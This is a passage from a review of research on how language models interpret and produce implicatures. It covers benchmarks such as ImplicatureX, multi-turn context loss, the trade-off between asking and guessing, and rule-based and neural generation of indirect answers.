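- **Natural conversation (50 items).** These are also from telephone calls. A speaker who says "We're close to the golf course" seems to imply that they play there, until it emerges that the house is taking up their time.

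The measurement treats common ground as a set of beliefs, each with a probability. Let b be the implied belief, u the remark that implies it and u× the remark that cancels it. To update its beliefs correctly, a model must recognise both the implicature and the cancellation. It recognises the implicature if it gives b a higher probability than not-b after u, and the cancellation if it gives b a lower probability after u× than before it.

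In the restaurant conversation, b is "Sam is not coming". A model that gives b a probability of 0.90 after "Sam has to work on Friday" and 0.20 after "Sam finishes at six" has updated correctly. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 would also count as a correct update, although an assistant that gave b a probability of 0.85 would still book a table for five.

To obtain the probabilities, the researchers showed each model the conversation and a sentence stating b, then asked whether the interpretation was true or false. For open models, they used the model's probabilities for the two answers. For OpenAI's models, they asked ten times and used the share of "true" answers. They varied the order of the options in both cases because models can favour whichever comes first.

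Two linguists checked a first batch of items for plausibility and agreed on 85 percent of them, and one linguist then checked the rest. For a human baseline, 90 people rated how likely the implied beliefs were on a seven-point scale, with five people rating each item. The researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale. They counted an implicature as recognised if its average rating was above the raters' own averages, and a cancellation as recognised if the average fell after people saw the cancelling remark.

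The table gives percentages for people and for the best of the largest models from each family, which included GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3. The best model varies from cell to cell.

| Group | People recognised | Best large model recognised | People recognised and updated | Best large model recognised and updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some, not all" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| News articles | 90 | 94 | 90 | 87 |
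| Written exchanges | 91 | 81 | 90 | 76 |
| Natural conversation | 78 | 60 | 72 | 40 |

Large models roughly matched people on the first two groups and fell well behind on natural conversation. One of the models that reached 40 percent for updating, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and thinking switched on, mainly had difficulty recognising implicatures rather than updating its beliefs. It recognised 21 of the 50 natural implicatures and lowered its belief in 20 of those 21, while people recognised 39 and updated on 36. Other models also had trouble updating. Llama 3.3, for example, recognised 30 and updated on only 18.

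People also treated cancellation as a matter of degree. In the natural conversations, the implicatures they had found most convincing tended to remain the most convincing after the cancelling remark. A listener may therefore be right to check rather than reverse their view. If the remark about Sam's hours is unclear, the restaurant assistant can ask what it means.

### Scores without the conversation

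Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also asked the models about each implied belief without showing them the conversation, so the models could answer only from what they already considered plausible. Llama 3.3 and the largest Qwen 2.5 model still answered "true" to every "some, not all" item. This is not very surprising, since "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is a sensible guess about the world whether or not anyone has said "some". So a model can get a perfect score on these items without interpreting a speaker.

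On natural conversation, the results with and without the dialogue differ a great deal between models:

| Model | Recognised with the conversation (%) | Answered "true" without it (%) | Recognised and updated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70 | 92 | 54 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 78 | 58 | 48 |
| Qwen 3 with thinking, 32 billion | 42 | 42 | 40 |
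| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 44 | 20 | 34 |

Llama 3.3, the best of the large models at recognising natural implicatures, did slightly better without seeing the conversation. Some small models scored higher than any large one, but Gemma's 70 percent is much less impressive given that it scored 92 percent without the dialogue. GPT-5.4 scored low, but seeing the conversation more than doubled its score, which is better evidence that the model was using what the speakers said.

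Every proposed interpretation in the recognition test is a genuine implicature, so a model that always answers "true" gets full marks. High scores for "some, not all" in other tests are also hard to interpret unless the researchers report what the model answers without the sentence, or include cases where the inference should be weak or absent. For instance, "Some athletes smoke" suggests "not all" much less strongly when the question was only whether any athletes smoke. The cancelling remark in ImplicatureX partly serves as such a check, because a model with a fixed belief would not lower it after the remark.

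### What true-or-false answers can show

In a further test, the researchers replaced the cancelling remark with one that supported the implicature or with an irrelevant one. GPT-5.4 with thinking kept its judgement after an irrelevant remark in 96 percent of the natural conversations. It responded correctly to supporting and cancelling remarks only about a third of the time (32 percent for both in the paper's text, but 34 percent for cancelling in its full results). Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them.

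The scoring rules probably account for part of this difference. To keep a belief, a model only has to stay on the same side of 50 percent, whether or not it was right initially. The smallest Qwen 3 model, without thinking, got a perfect score for keeping its beliefs even though it recognised none of the implicatures. But to respond correctly to a cancelling remark, a model must first have recognised the implicature.

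The ten-answer method can also make OpenAI's models fail the cancellation test however well they understand the cancelling remark. If GPT-5.4 answers "false" all ten times before the remark, its share of "true" answers cannot fall. Another control fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced the subtle cancellations with explicit denials of the implicature, GPT-5.4 with thinking lowered its belief in only 50 percent of the natural conversations, not far above the 44 percent in which it had accepted the implicature. For open models the measure overstates success, because it counts any fall, however small. The same small Qwen model that recognised nothing was still credited with recognising 52 percent of the natural cancellations, about what random fluctuation would produce.

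With only 50 natural conversations, the margin of error on a score of 60 percent is about 14 points either way, so Llama 3.3 is hard to distinguish from random guessing. The human figures are also not strictly comparable, because they are averages of five people's ratings on a scale, not individual "true" or "false" answers.

More importantly for a dialogue system, a model that correctly judges a sentence about a conversation may still respond wrongly when it takes part in one. It might rate "Sam is not coming" as less likely after the second remark and still book a table for five. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest having models continue the conversation and checking whether their continuations are consistent with the updated belief, but they did not do this because people would have had to judge every continuation. In their format, the cancelling remark also directly follows the remark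 it cancels, so ImplicatureX tests whether a model can revise an implicature but not whether it can remember one across a long conversation.

### Losing details spread over several messages

There is much more evidence on whether models keep track of what users state openly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the complete instructions for 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, into pieces. In one problem, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages reveal how many snowballs Jay makes an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

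These details are missing at first rather than implied, so the study does not measure implicature. But a model that loses track of explicit details is unlikely to do better with details the user only hinted at.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models and found that scores were on average 39 percent lower when the details of an instruction arrived gradually than when the model received the full instruction at once. GPT-4.1, for instance, solved 91.7 percent of the arithmetic problems when it had the whole problem and 70.7 percent when the details arrived gradually. It solved 89.7 percent when it received the same pieces as a list in a single message, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Splitting the instruction across two messages was enough to lower scores in the two models they tested for this.

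The models mainly became less reliable. Their best attempts at a task were on average only 16 percent worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to give a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to rely on that answer when new details arrived. They also gave less weight to the middle of the conversation than to the first and last messages. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others.

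Repeating the user's earlier messages helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 percent when given the full instruction at once and 59.1 percent when the details were spread over several messages. Restating every earlier detail in each new message raised the lower score to 65.3 percent, and restating them all once at the end raised it to 76.6 percent. The model still scored below 93.0 percent with all the details restated, which suggests that its own earlier replies interfered.

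Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models can do the tasks but misjudge what the user wants. They report that a method for closing this gap greatly reduced the loss. This explanation brings the problem closer to pragmatics. A person who heard only the question about Jay would realise that the speaker had left something out and ask for it, whereas a model that invents the missing numbers treats an unfinished request as complete.

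Newer models still score lower when instructions arrive in pieces. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models and found drops of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and up to 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. Grok had the best score on complete instructions but not the smallest drop. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of drop on questions that require combining several facts. Letting the model search for documents did not remove it, partly because the search tool found different documents when the question came in pieces.

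Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' actual questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 afterwards. The cause is harder to isolate here because follow-up questions may simply be harder than first ones, whereas Laban and colleagues excluded that possibility by using the same task in both conditions.

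### The model's own replies as part of the problem

Removing a model's earlier replies from the input might help if early mistakes mislead it. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), keeping those replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success on 48 tasks from 89.6 to 68.8 percent. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for code using one method and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model carried over a setting from the old method, but it wrote correct code when its previous reply was left out of the input.

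The effect is not always good, however. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced every earlier reply with the single word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the last message again. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations now succeeded, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Some of these reversals were probably due to chance, since repeated runs did not always agree. On average, the change helped most when the model had to choose commands for other software and hurt when it was writing code.

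None of these studies looked at implicature, where deleting the assistant's replies carries a particular risk. "Sam has to work on Friday" implies that Sam isn't coming because it answers the assistant's question about whether everyone can make it. If a developer replaces that question with "Acknowledged", the remark may convey only that Sam is working.

Huang and colleagues got their best results by replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, which often worked better than keeping the full text. A summary could preserve the question that gives an indirect answer its meaning. But if the assistant's reply "So that's a table for five" was summarized as "The table is for five", the conversation would now present the implicature as fact, and the model would have less reason to change the booking after reading that Sam finishes at six.

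## Replying to what the speaker meant

A user who writes "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" to an assistant probably wants help fixing it, although the message contains no request. In a multiple-choice test, a model would only have to pick "wants advice" from a list. In a conversation, it has to notice the implied request without being prompted to look for one, and then write a helpful reply. A model can therefore do well on the test and still reply badly in conversation.

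Sieker and Zarrieß use the question "How old is the current king of France?" to illustrate why answering takes more work than judging an answer. Someone who judges the reply "There is no king of France" only has to see that it rejects the question's assumption. Someone who answers the question has to notice the assumption, decide not to accept it, and word the correction. In their data on false political claims, GPT-4o had rejected the claim in its own answer in 60.9 percent of the cases where it later correctly judged a reply to the same question. In the rest, it had not clearly rejected the claim. These items test false assumptions, not implicatures.

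### Comparing a reply with two reference replies

The free-response test by Yerukola and colleagues measures whether a model's own reply fits what a speaker meant. One item works as follows:

1. The model reads a short story. Annie and Kelly are discussing the summer, and Annie asks how many books Kelly plans to read. Kelly answers with an exaggeration about a million books.
2. The researchers have two interpretations of the answer, taken from an existing multiple-choice test. The true one is that Kelly wants to read a lot, and the literal one is that she has a list of a million books.
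3. GPT-4 writes a short exchange for each interpretation, in which Kelly states it outright and Annie responds. If Kelly plainly means that she wants to read a lot, Annie says, "That sounds like a great plan, Kelly!" If Kelly really has a million books on her list, Annie remarks on how ambitious that is.
4. The model being tested sees only the story and Kelly's original answer, and writes Annie's reply. In the example it writes, "That's quite an ambitious reading list, Kelly."
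5. GPT-4 decides which of the two reference replies this resembles more. Here it is the literal one, so the model fails the item.

The test assumes that a listener who has understood an indirect remark will respond as if the speaker had said the same thing directly. As a check on GPT-4's judgements, nine students assessed whether replies by one model, Mistral-Instruct, captured the speaker's meaning. Any two students agreed on about 80 percent of the replies, and GPT-4 agreed with a student 77 percent of the time. A method that compared the replies' embeddings, without access to the story, agreed with a student 74 percent of the time.

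The example also shows a weakness of the method, since a reply doesn't always reveal how the listener interpreted the remark. Annie could understand Kelly and still say "That's quite an ambitious reading list", either as a joke or because reading a lot in one summer is ambitious.

This matters most for flouted maxims, where the models scored below chance. In one story, two people are discussing a bad date when one says, "Oh, it's such a pleasant day today." The models failed to recognise this as an attempt to change the subject. But a reply about the weather could come from a friend who took the hint or from one who missed it. Some of the lowest scores may therefore reflect the test's limits as well as the models'.

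### Supplying the meaning

The models averaged 50 to 55 percent overall, close to guessing, but their scores varied by kind of remark. They did best on indirect requests such as "Can you pass the salt?", possibly because the standard responses to these are common in training text. The Llama 2 models improved with size and were slightly better than the others on metaphors. The multiple-choice version was easier on average, most consistently for flouted maxims, but how much easier depended on the model and the kind of remark, and in some cases it was harder.

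Yerukola and colleagues then gave the models increasing amounts of help. With chain-of-thought prompting, Mistral-Instruct reached 60 percent. Telling a model that the remark was not literal, or that Kelly was being ironic, added little, but telling it the true meaning helped much more. Mistral-Instruct reached 75 percent when given both the true meaning and the figure of speech.

At that point the model no longer has to interpret anything, so the remaining errors must come from using the meaning in a reply or from the scoring, which probably accounts for a fair share of them. Suppose the students and GPT-4 mislabel replies independently of one another. If students agree with each other 80 percent of the time, each mislabels about 11 percent of replies, and if GPT-4 agrees with them 77 percent of the time, it mislabels about 15 percent. A model that always replied suitably would then score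 only about 85 percent, and a score of 75 percent would mean that about 86 percent of its replies were suitable. On these assumptions, the model fails about one time in seven even when it has the meaning, rather than one in four. The same correction hardly changes the scores near 50 percent.

Those models date from 2023. *AURA* (2026) reports a newer free-response result for an assistant that works out what a user wants before deciding what information to look up. The test has 100 queries whose wording hides what the user needs, and GPT-4o-mini scores each reply from 0 to 1 on how well it meets that need. Replies to the literal question averaged 0.22. A version of the assistant that could look things up but lacked a separate step for working out the user's intention averaged 0.73, and adding that step raised the average to 0.80.

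The separate step helped most when the wording of a query was furthest from what the speaker needed. On a smaller set of 25 queries, the assistant scored 0.80 when it inferred the intention and 0.86 when it was given the true one. Like Mistral-Instruct, it still fell short when given the intention, but it met most of the need without being told. The two tests use different scales and materials, so they cannot be compared more closely.

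### Telling the model what kind of reply to give

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) divide messages to an assistant into three classes according to what a cooperative reply should do first. Information-seeking messages, such as "I keep hearing about X and I do not get it", call for an explanation. Direction-seeking messages, such as a message about a crashing laptop, call for advice or next steps. Expressive messages, such as "I feel so relieved today", call for acknowledgement.

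They wrote ten messages of each class and ran three experiments. In the first, 51 people sorted the messages after reading brief definitions. Agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and for a typical message about 72 percent of people chose the most popular class. GPT-4o chose the same class as most people for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22 and GPT-3.5 for 10, the number expected from random guessing among three classes.

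In the second experiment, 84 people rated replies by five models for relevance and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the replies came from an ordinary prompt. For the other half, the prompt also included the class of the message and what a reply should do, for instance that the user was seeking guidance and the reply should give actionable steps. The extra information raised both ratings by about 0.27 points, a little under a third of a standard deviation. Relevance rose from roughly 3.94 to 4.21 and quality from 3.64 to 3.90. The choice of model mattered more, since the lowest-rated model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was 0.8 points below the average for relevance and 1.2 below for quality.

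The gain seemed larger for direction-seeking and expressive messages than for information-seeking ones, where quality rose by only 0.07, but the differences between classes were not statistically significant.

In the third experiment, 29 new people compared ten pairs of replies side by side and preferred the reply written with the extra information 67.6 percent of the time. This figure is weak evidence about replies in general, because Hota and Jokinen chose the ten pairs from those whose ratings differed by more than two points in the second experiment. Their significance test also treats all 290 choices as independent, although they come from 29 people judging the same ten pairs.

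Hota and Jokinen caution that their prompt is an intervention and does not measure the models' own ability to infer what a user means, because the researchers supplied the class of each message. An assistant in use would have to infer the class and would sometimes be wrong. Several of the messages also state the request openly, so the model does not need to infer it. One describes a struggle with deadlines and then asks, "Can you recommend any effective strategies or tools". In one of the preferred pairs, the reply to the ordinary prompt described the user ("The user is expressing their positive feelings"), while the other reply addressed the user directly. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from clearer instructions to weak models.

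### When an assistant acts on the literal request

A clumsy reply briefly irritates the user, but an assistant that can change settings, send emails or delete files can do real damage by following a request too literally. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 requests that leave something important unsaid. A user who says "Delete old documents to free up space", for example, does not mean active projects or files with no backup. A user who says "Forward the project email thread to the new vendor" assumes that the assistant will first remove internal comments about pricing.

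Each request comes with a simulated iPhone. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by following a text file that lists the apps, their settings and what each action does. The assistant can take up to 50 steps to look things up and act, but it cannot ask the user anything. GPT-5.2 then checks the assistant's actions against a list of requirements, usually three to five.

In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The literal request takes two actions, pairing and connecting. But the phone is set to stereo, so each person would hear only one channel, and the sound balance is skewed to the right, so one earbud would be louder. The assistant has to find and change both settings, then resume the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it.

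The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 percent of the scenarios, meaning it met every requirement in them, and it met an average of 72.7 percent of the requirements per scenario. GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5 percent, Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.5 percent, and the best open model, from DeepSeek, passed 27.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, 50 percent, on scenarios with a risk of irreversible harm. Extended thinking added at most 1.5 points.

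Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts in which the assistant could have found the missing information. A common failure was to act without checking sources such as the calendar or the accessibility settings. Assistants also switched on a feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary.

The scores do not measure how often assistants fail in everyday use, because the researchers built the test from hard cases. They revised draft scenarios until a leading model failed and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

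The scenarios also require some inferences that are not implicatures. A user who has never heard of mono audio cannot have implied that the assistant should switch it on. The user conveyed only that two people want to listen to the same podcast, and the assistant has to work out the rest from how earbuds behave. The request to delete old documents is closer to Grice's cases, since the speaker expects the listener to see that "old documents" means the ones nobody needs. The distinction hardly matters to the user, because in both cases the assistant followed the request literally and the result was wrong.

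### Asking or guessing

The assistants in that study had to guess, but an assistant that can talk to the user can also ask. It should ask if the chance that its guess is wrong, multiplied by the trouble a wrong guess would cause, exceeds the trouble of answering a question. Suppose answering a question causes the user one unit of trouble. If an assistant is 90 percent sure that Sam is not coming to dinner, and correcting a table of the wrong size would take five units, guessing causes 0.5 units on average, so the assistant should book without asking. If it is 99 percent sure that nobody needs a folder, but losing the folder would cause 1,000 units, guessing causes 10 on average, so it should ask.

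Current models lean strongly towards guessing what an ambiguous request means. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four models ambiguous requests without telling them so. One request might mention seniority, which could mean age, rank or length of service. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, corrected wrong assumptions and answered relevant questions. It replied to any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment." All four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, usually answered straight away and hardly ever asked anything.

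The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 with no special instruction, with an instruction to ask whenever a request is ambiguous, and with a longer prompt they had tuned using earlier mistakes. The table compares the results. A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

| Task | Instruction | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Average length | Clean conversations (%) |
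|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.90 | 31.8 |
| General knowledge | Ask if ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.20 | 24.6 |
| General knowledge | Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.10 | 39.5 |
| Database queries | None | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.84 | 36.0 |
| Database queries | Ask if ambiguous | 0.34 | 0.99 | 3.33 | 17.4 |
| Database queries | Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.09 | 2.00 | 44.8 |
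| Charts | None | 1.16 | 0.00 | 1.83 | 19.9 |
| Charts | Ask if ambiguous | 0.73 | 0.08 | 2.30 | 29.6 |
| Charts | Tuned prompt | 0.93 | 0.03 | 2.05 | 32.0 |

Telling the model to ask questions cut wrong assumptions by more than a third on charts and by about two thirds on the other tasks. But on general knowledge and database queries, the model asked so many needless questions that clean conversations became rarer. For instance, it kept asking about finer details of a point the user had already settled, or asked the user to confirm something it had inferred correctly. On charts, asking helped overall, probably because a chart leaves only a few things open, such as which column goes on which axis.

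The tuned prompt did best on every task, but most of its conversations still contained at least one fault. Dutta and colleagues tuned it on conversations from the same three test sets, so it may perform worse elsewhere. Accuracy at the end of the exchange differed little between the prompts because the simulated user always corrected mistakes. The test therefore understates the harm of a wrong guess when an assistant has already deleted something.

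Another method had the model generate eight possible interpretations and ask only if they differed enough. It did no better than giving no instruction, with clean conversations 29.6, 35.8 and 20.6 percent of the time on the three tasks, probably because it detects only the model's own uncertainty. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong assumptions often came from defaulting to the best-known interpretation, such as the American version of something when the user meant the British one. If all eight interpretations share that default, they agree and the model doesn't ask. The same would happen with an implicature that a model consistently takes literally. Literal readings are the most common error on multiple-choice tests.

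Asking about an implicature has another drawback that these tests don't measure. People often answer indirectly to be polite, and "Do you mean you don't want to have dinner with me?" makes the speaker state outright the refusal that "I'd rather just go to bed" was meant to soften. An assistant could instead act on its inference and say so, as in "I've booked for five, since Sam is working", which lets the user correct it without answering a question. Neither Dutta and colleagues nor the next experiment, on clarifying questions, tested this option.

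### How questions affect the user's judgement

Clarifying questions also change how carefully people read what follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a group dinner. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the request. In the smart-lock task, for example, the user needs the lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves, and the faulty answer fits their choice but recommends a lock that takes two weeks to arrive.

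People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, although they did not report more trust in the assistant. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the other group, and accepted more answers without changes:

| | No questions (%) | Two questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers | 61 | 76 |
| Accepted faulty answers | 39 | 52 |

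People had good reason to accept more of the correct answers, since the questions had tailored those answers to their preferences. But acceptance of faulty answers rose almost as much, so the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them). The questions made people more likely to accept an answer, but not noticeably better or worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

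People were also more likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 percent of the answers with such a fault and named the broken requirement in 23 percent of cases. When the fault was in the part the assistant had not asked about, they accepted 43 percent and named the requirement in 37 percent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel understood about more than they were asked. On this account, someone who has just discussed installing the lock assumes that the assistant has dealt with the installation, including the deadline.

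In the experiment, people who felt better understood also accepted more answers that ignored what they had asked for, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an assistant has understood a request. The experiment does not show how often real assistants make such mistakes, because the researchers used language models to prepare the questions and answers in advance and planted the faults.

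## Producing implicatures

If a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for tonight and the restaurant is full, the assistant could reply "No", "No, they're full until Friday" or just "They're full until Friday", which leaves the user to infer the "no". To produce the last reply deliberately, a system has to decide whether an indirect answer is appropriate, what it can leave out, and whether this user will work out the missing part.

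A rule-based program from the 1990s made these decisions in separate, visible steps. A neural network that writes a reply word by word does not, so the older program shows more clearly what the task involves.

### Planning a full answer and cutting it down

*A Hybrid Reasoning Model for Indirect Answers* (Green and Carberry, 1994) described a program that used one set of rules both to interpret and to generate indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. Their fuller account, *Interpreting and Generating Indirect Answers* (1999), also tested the program's output on people.

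The program treats an indirect answer as a longer answer with the "yes" or "no" removed. It first plans a full answer, made up of the direct answer and supporting information such as a reason or a condition. It then deletes whatever the listener could infer from the rest. In one exchange, someone says to a person who is about to travel, "you'll probably get a car won't you", and the traveller replies, "I can't drive." The program's rules produce this reply as follows:

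1. The question creates an expectation that the traveller will say whether they are getting a car. The traveller believes they are not, so the program selects its plan for a "no" answer.
2. This plan has room for supporting information, such as an obstacle or a contrasting fact. Among the traveller's beliefs, the program finds an obstacle, which is that the traveller can't drive.
3. The program checks whether the information would be appropriate. The traveller must believe that being unable to drive is what prevents them from getting a car. The connection must also be plausible given what the traveller assumes both people take for granted, in this case that people normally get a car only if they can drive.
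4. The program checks whether there is a reason to volunteer the information. One reason is that the questioner seems to expect the opposite answer and may not accept a bare "no". The wording of the question shows that the questioner expects a "yes", so the full answer becomes "No. I can't drive."
5. The program tries deleting each part and runs its own interpretation rules on what remains, as if it were the questioner. "I can't drive" still leads to "no" as the best interpretation, so the program deletes the "No". It keeps "I can't drive" because the questioner could not infer that from anything else.

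The last step determines whether the hearer will recover the implicature. Formal speaker models also choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, but they use probabilities.

Green and Carberry identified eight reasons for volunteering information, which they grouped under efficiency, accuracy and politeness. Each can lead to an indirect answer:

| Aim | Reason for adding information | Question | Indirect answer |
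|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Explain an unexpected answer | Will you get a car? | "I can't drive." |
| Efficiency | Answer the likely next question | Did you have a hotel in mind? | "There's a Holiday Inn right near where I'm working." |
| Accuracy | Point out an untypical case | Do you have a pet? | "We have a turtle." |
| Accuracy | Say how far the answer holds | Have you gotten the letters yet? | "I've gotten the letter from X." |
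| Accuracy | State a condition | Can I change the reservation tomorrow? | "If it's still available." |
| Politeness | Excuse a refusal | Are you going shopping tonight? (from someone who needs a lift) | "My car's not running." |
| Politeness | Make up for bad news | Did you wash the dishes? | "I brought you some flowers." |
| Politeness | Offer a substitute | Do you have Verdi's *Otello* or *Aida*? | "We have Rigoletto." |

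The program can delete more than the "yes" or "no". When someone at an office asks whether Mark is there, it plans five statements: "No", "He's at home", "He's caring for his daughter", "His daughter has the measles", and "He's logged on". It then deletes the first three, because a listener can infer them step by step from the fourth. The reply becomes "His daughter has the measles, but he's logged on."

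### What readers made of the program's answers

In one test, ten people read 19 short exchanges between a laboratory manager and a robot. Fourteen of the robot's replies counted as indirect answers under the program's rules, and the other five were irrelevant remarks. Nobody interpreted an indirect "yes" as a "no" or the reverse. But when people interpreted a reply as a yes or a no, they said they were uncertain 28 percent of the time. In one exchange, the manager asks whether there is a yellow ball on the floor, and the robot says that the mouse pushed it off the table. All ten people took this as a yes, but seven were unsure.

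In the other test, ten people chose the best of four replies to each of 11 questions. For nine of the questions, one reply contained information that the program would volunteer, and people chose that reply 80 times out of 90. Replies that tried to make up for bad news were the least popular, chosen by only four of the ten people. Every reply included a plain "yes" or "no", so the test shows that people like an explanation with their answer, but not whether they would accept the explanation alone.

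The program cannot choose an indirect answer out of tact. It deletes the direct answer for brevity whenever the listener could infer it, and Green and Carberry left open when a speaker should state the answer anyway. A user who asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat should be told "no", even if a remark about poisonings would imply it. The program also relies on hand-written facts about cars, measles and everything else it discusses, so it works only in the small domains its developers have described.

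### Rewriting direct requests as indirect ones

Neural systems can learn from examples instead. *DIRECT* (Takayama, Kajiwara and Arase, 2021) builds on MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations in which one person plays a customer looking for services such as hotels and restaurants, and another plays the booking system. For each customer message, a crowd worker read the conversation so far and wrote two new versions with the same intention, one more direct and one more indirect, producing 71,498 pairs.

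In one conversation, the system asks about price and the customer originally asks for something moderate. The indirect version is "I dont want to overspend but remember its also vacation", and the direct version asks for a place that is neither too expensive nor too cheap. Other workers checked the versions written for the test conversations and judged that 99.7 percent of the direct ones and 95.0 percent of the indirect ones kept the original intention.

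The indirect versions in the DIRECT collection were about a quarter longer on average (15.6 words against 12.4), whereas Green and Carberry's program makes an answer indirect by shortening it. Many of the differences between the direct and indirect versions seem to be matters of politeness. "Is there any" is one of the most common phrases in the indirect versions, and "find me a" is the most common in the direct ones. A customer who asks "Is there any cheap hotel nearby?" is using a standard polite form, and the listener hardly needs to infer anything.

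Takayama and colleagues had models make indirect messages direct, make direct messages indirect, and rank versions of a message by directness. They mainly used BART, a sequence-to-sequence transformer pretrained on general text, for the two rewriting tasks. They scored the rewrites with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much their words and phrases overlap with those of a human version.

| Model | Indirect to direct (BLEU) | Direct to indirect (BLEU) |
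|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained only on DIRECT, with the conversation | 25.2 | 19.8 |
| BART, without the conversation | 32.5 | 27.1 |
| BART, with the conversation | 33.8 | 26.5 |

Every model scored lower at making messages indirect than at making them direct. Giving BART the conversation slightly improved its direct rewrites but not its indirect ones, although the meaning of an indirect remark often depends on what was said before it.

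BLEU probably exaggerates the difficulty, because there are many ways to hint at something and BLEU gives credit only for wording similar to one worker's. In one conversation, the system gives a restaurant's address and offers to book a table, and the customer asks roughly where the place is. The worker's indirect version of the question is "Was hoping you could tell me what direction to head in", and BART's is "I have no idea where anything is at in this town." Takayama and colleagues count BART's version as a failure to keep the intention, but a helpful clerk would probably take it as a request for directions. The transformer without general training wrote something about "them leaving a ticket", which clearly fails to keep the intention.

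In the ranking task, BERT put the three versions of a message (direct, original and indirect) in the right order 81.6 percent of the time without seeing the conversation, and 81.3 percent of the time with it. A simple formula based only on which words occurred was right 54.0 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. These results suggest that directness in this collection is largely a matter of wording, so a model could learn to sound indirect without learning to predict what a listener will infer. The models were also learning to write as customers, and an assistant needs to be tactful about different things.

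### Clues for some listeners but not others

Whether an implicature succeeds depends on what the listener knows. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether language models take this into account when they imply something, using Visual Allusions, a game based on the rules of the board game Dixit. Each of four players holds cards with surreal pictures. One player, the storyteller, secretly picks a card and gives a clue to it. The others each add one of their own cards that fits the clue, then vote on which card was the storyteller's. The storyteller scores three points if some but not all of them guess correctly, and nothing otherwise.

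Seven models played 100 games. The table shows how often all, none or some of the other players solved each model's clues.

| Storyteller | All guessed (%) | None guessed (%) | Some guessed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.3 | 7.8 | 39.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.3 | 3.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.8 | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | 3.5 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.4 | 2.8 | 22.8 |
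| GPT-5 | 74.7 | 0.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.6 | 1.8 | 22.5 |

Most of the models' clues were too obvious. A storyteller who always succeeded would have earned about 11 points a game in that role, but Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 4.1 and GPT-5 averaged 2.6. In separate three-player games, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better when they could remember the previous three rounds, but more than three quarters of their clues were still obvious.

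Ahuja and colleagues describe the clues as overly literal, but some are obvious without being literal. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 wrote "Too many heads of department", a pun that contains the word "heads".

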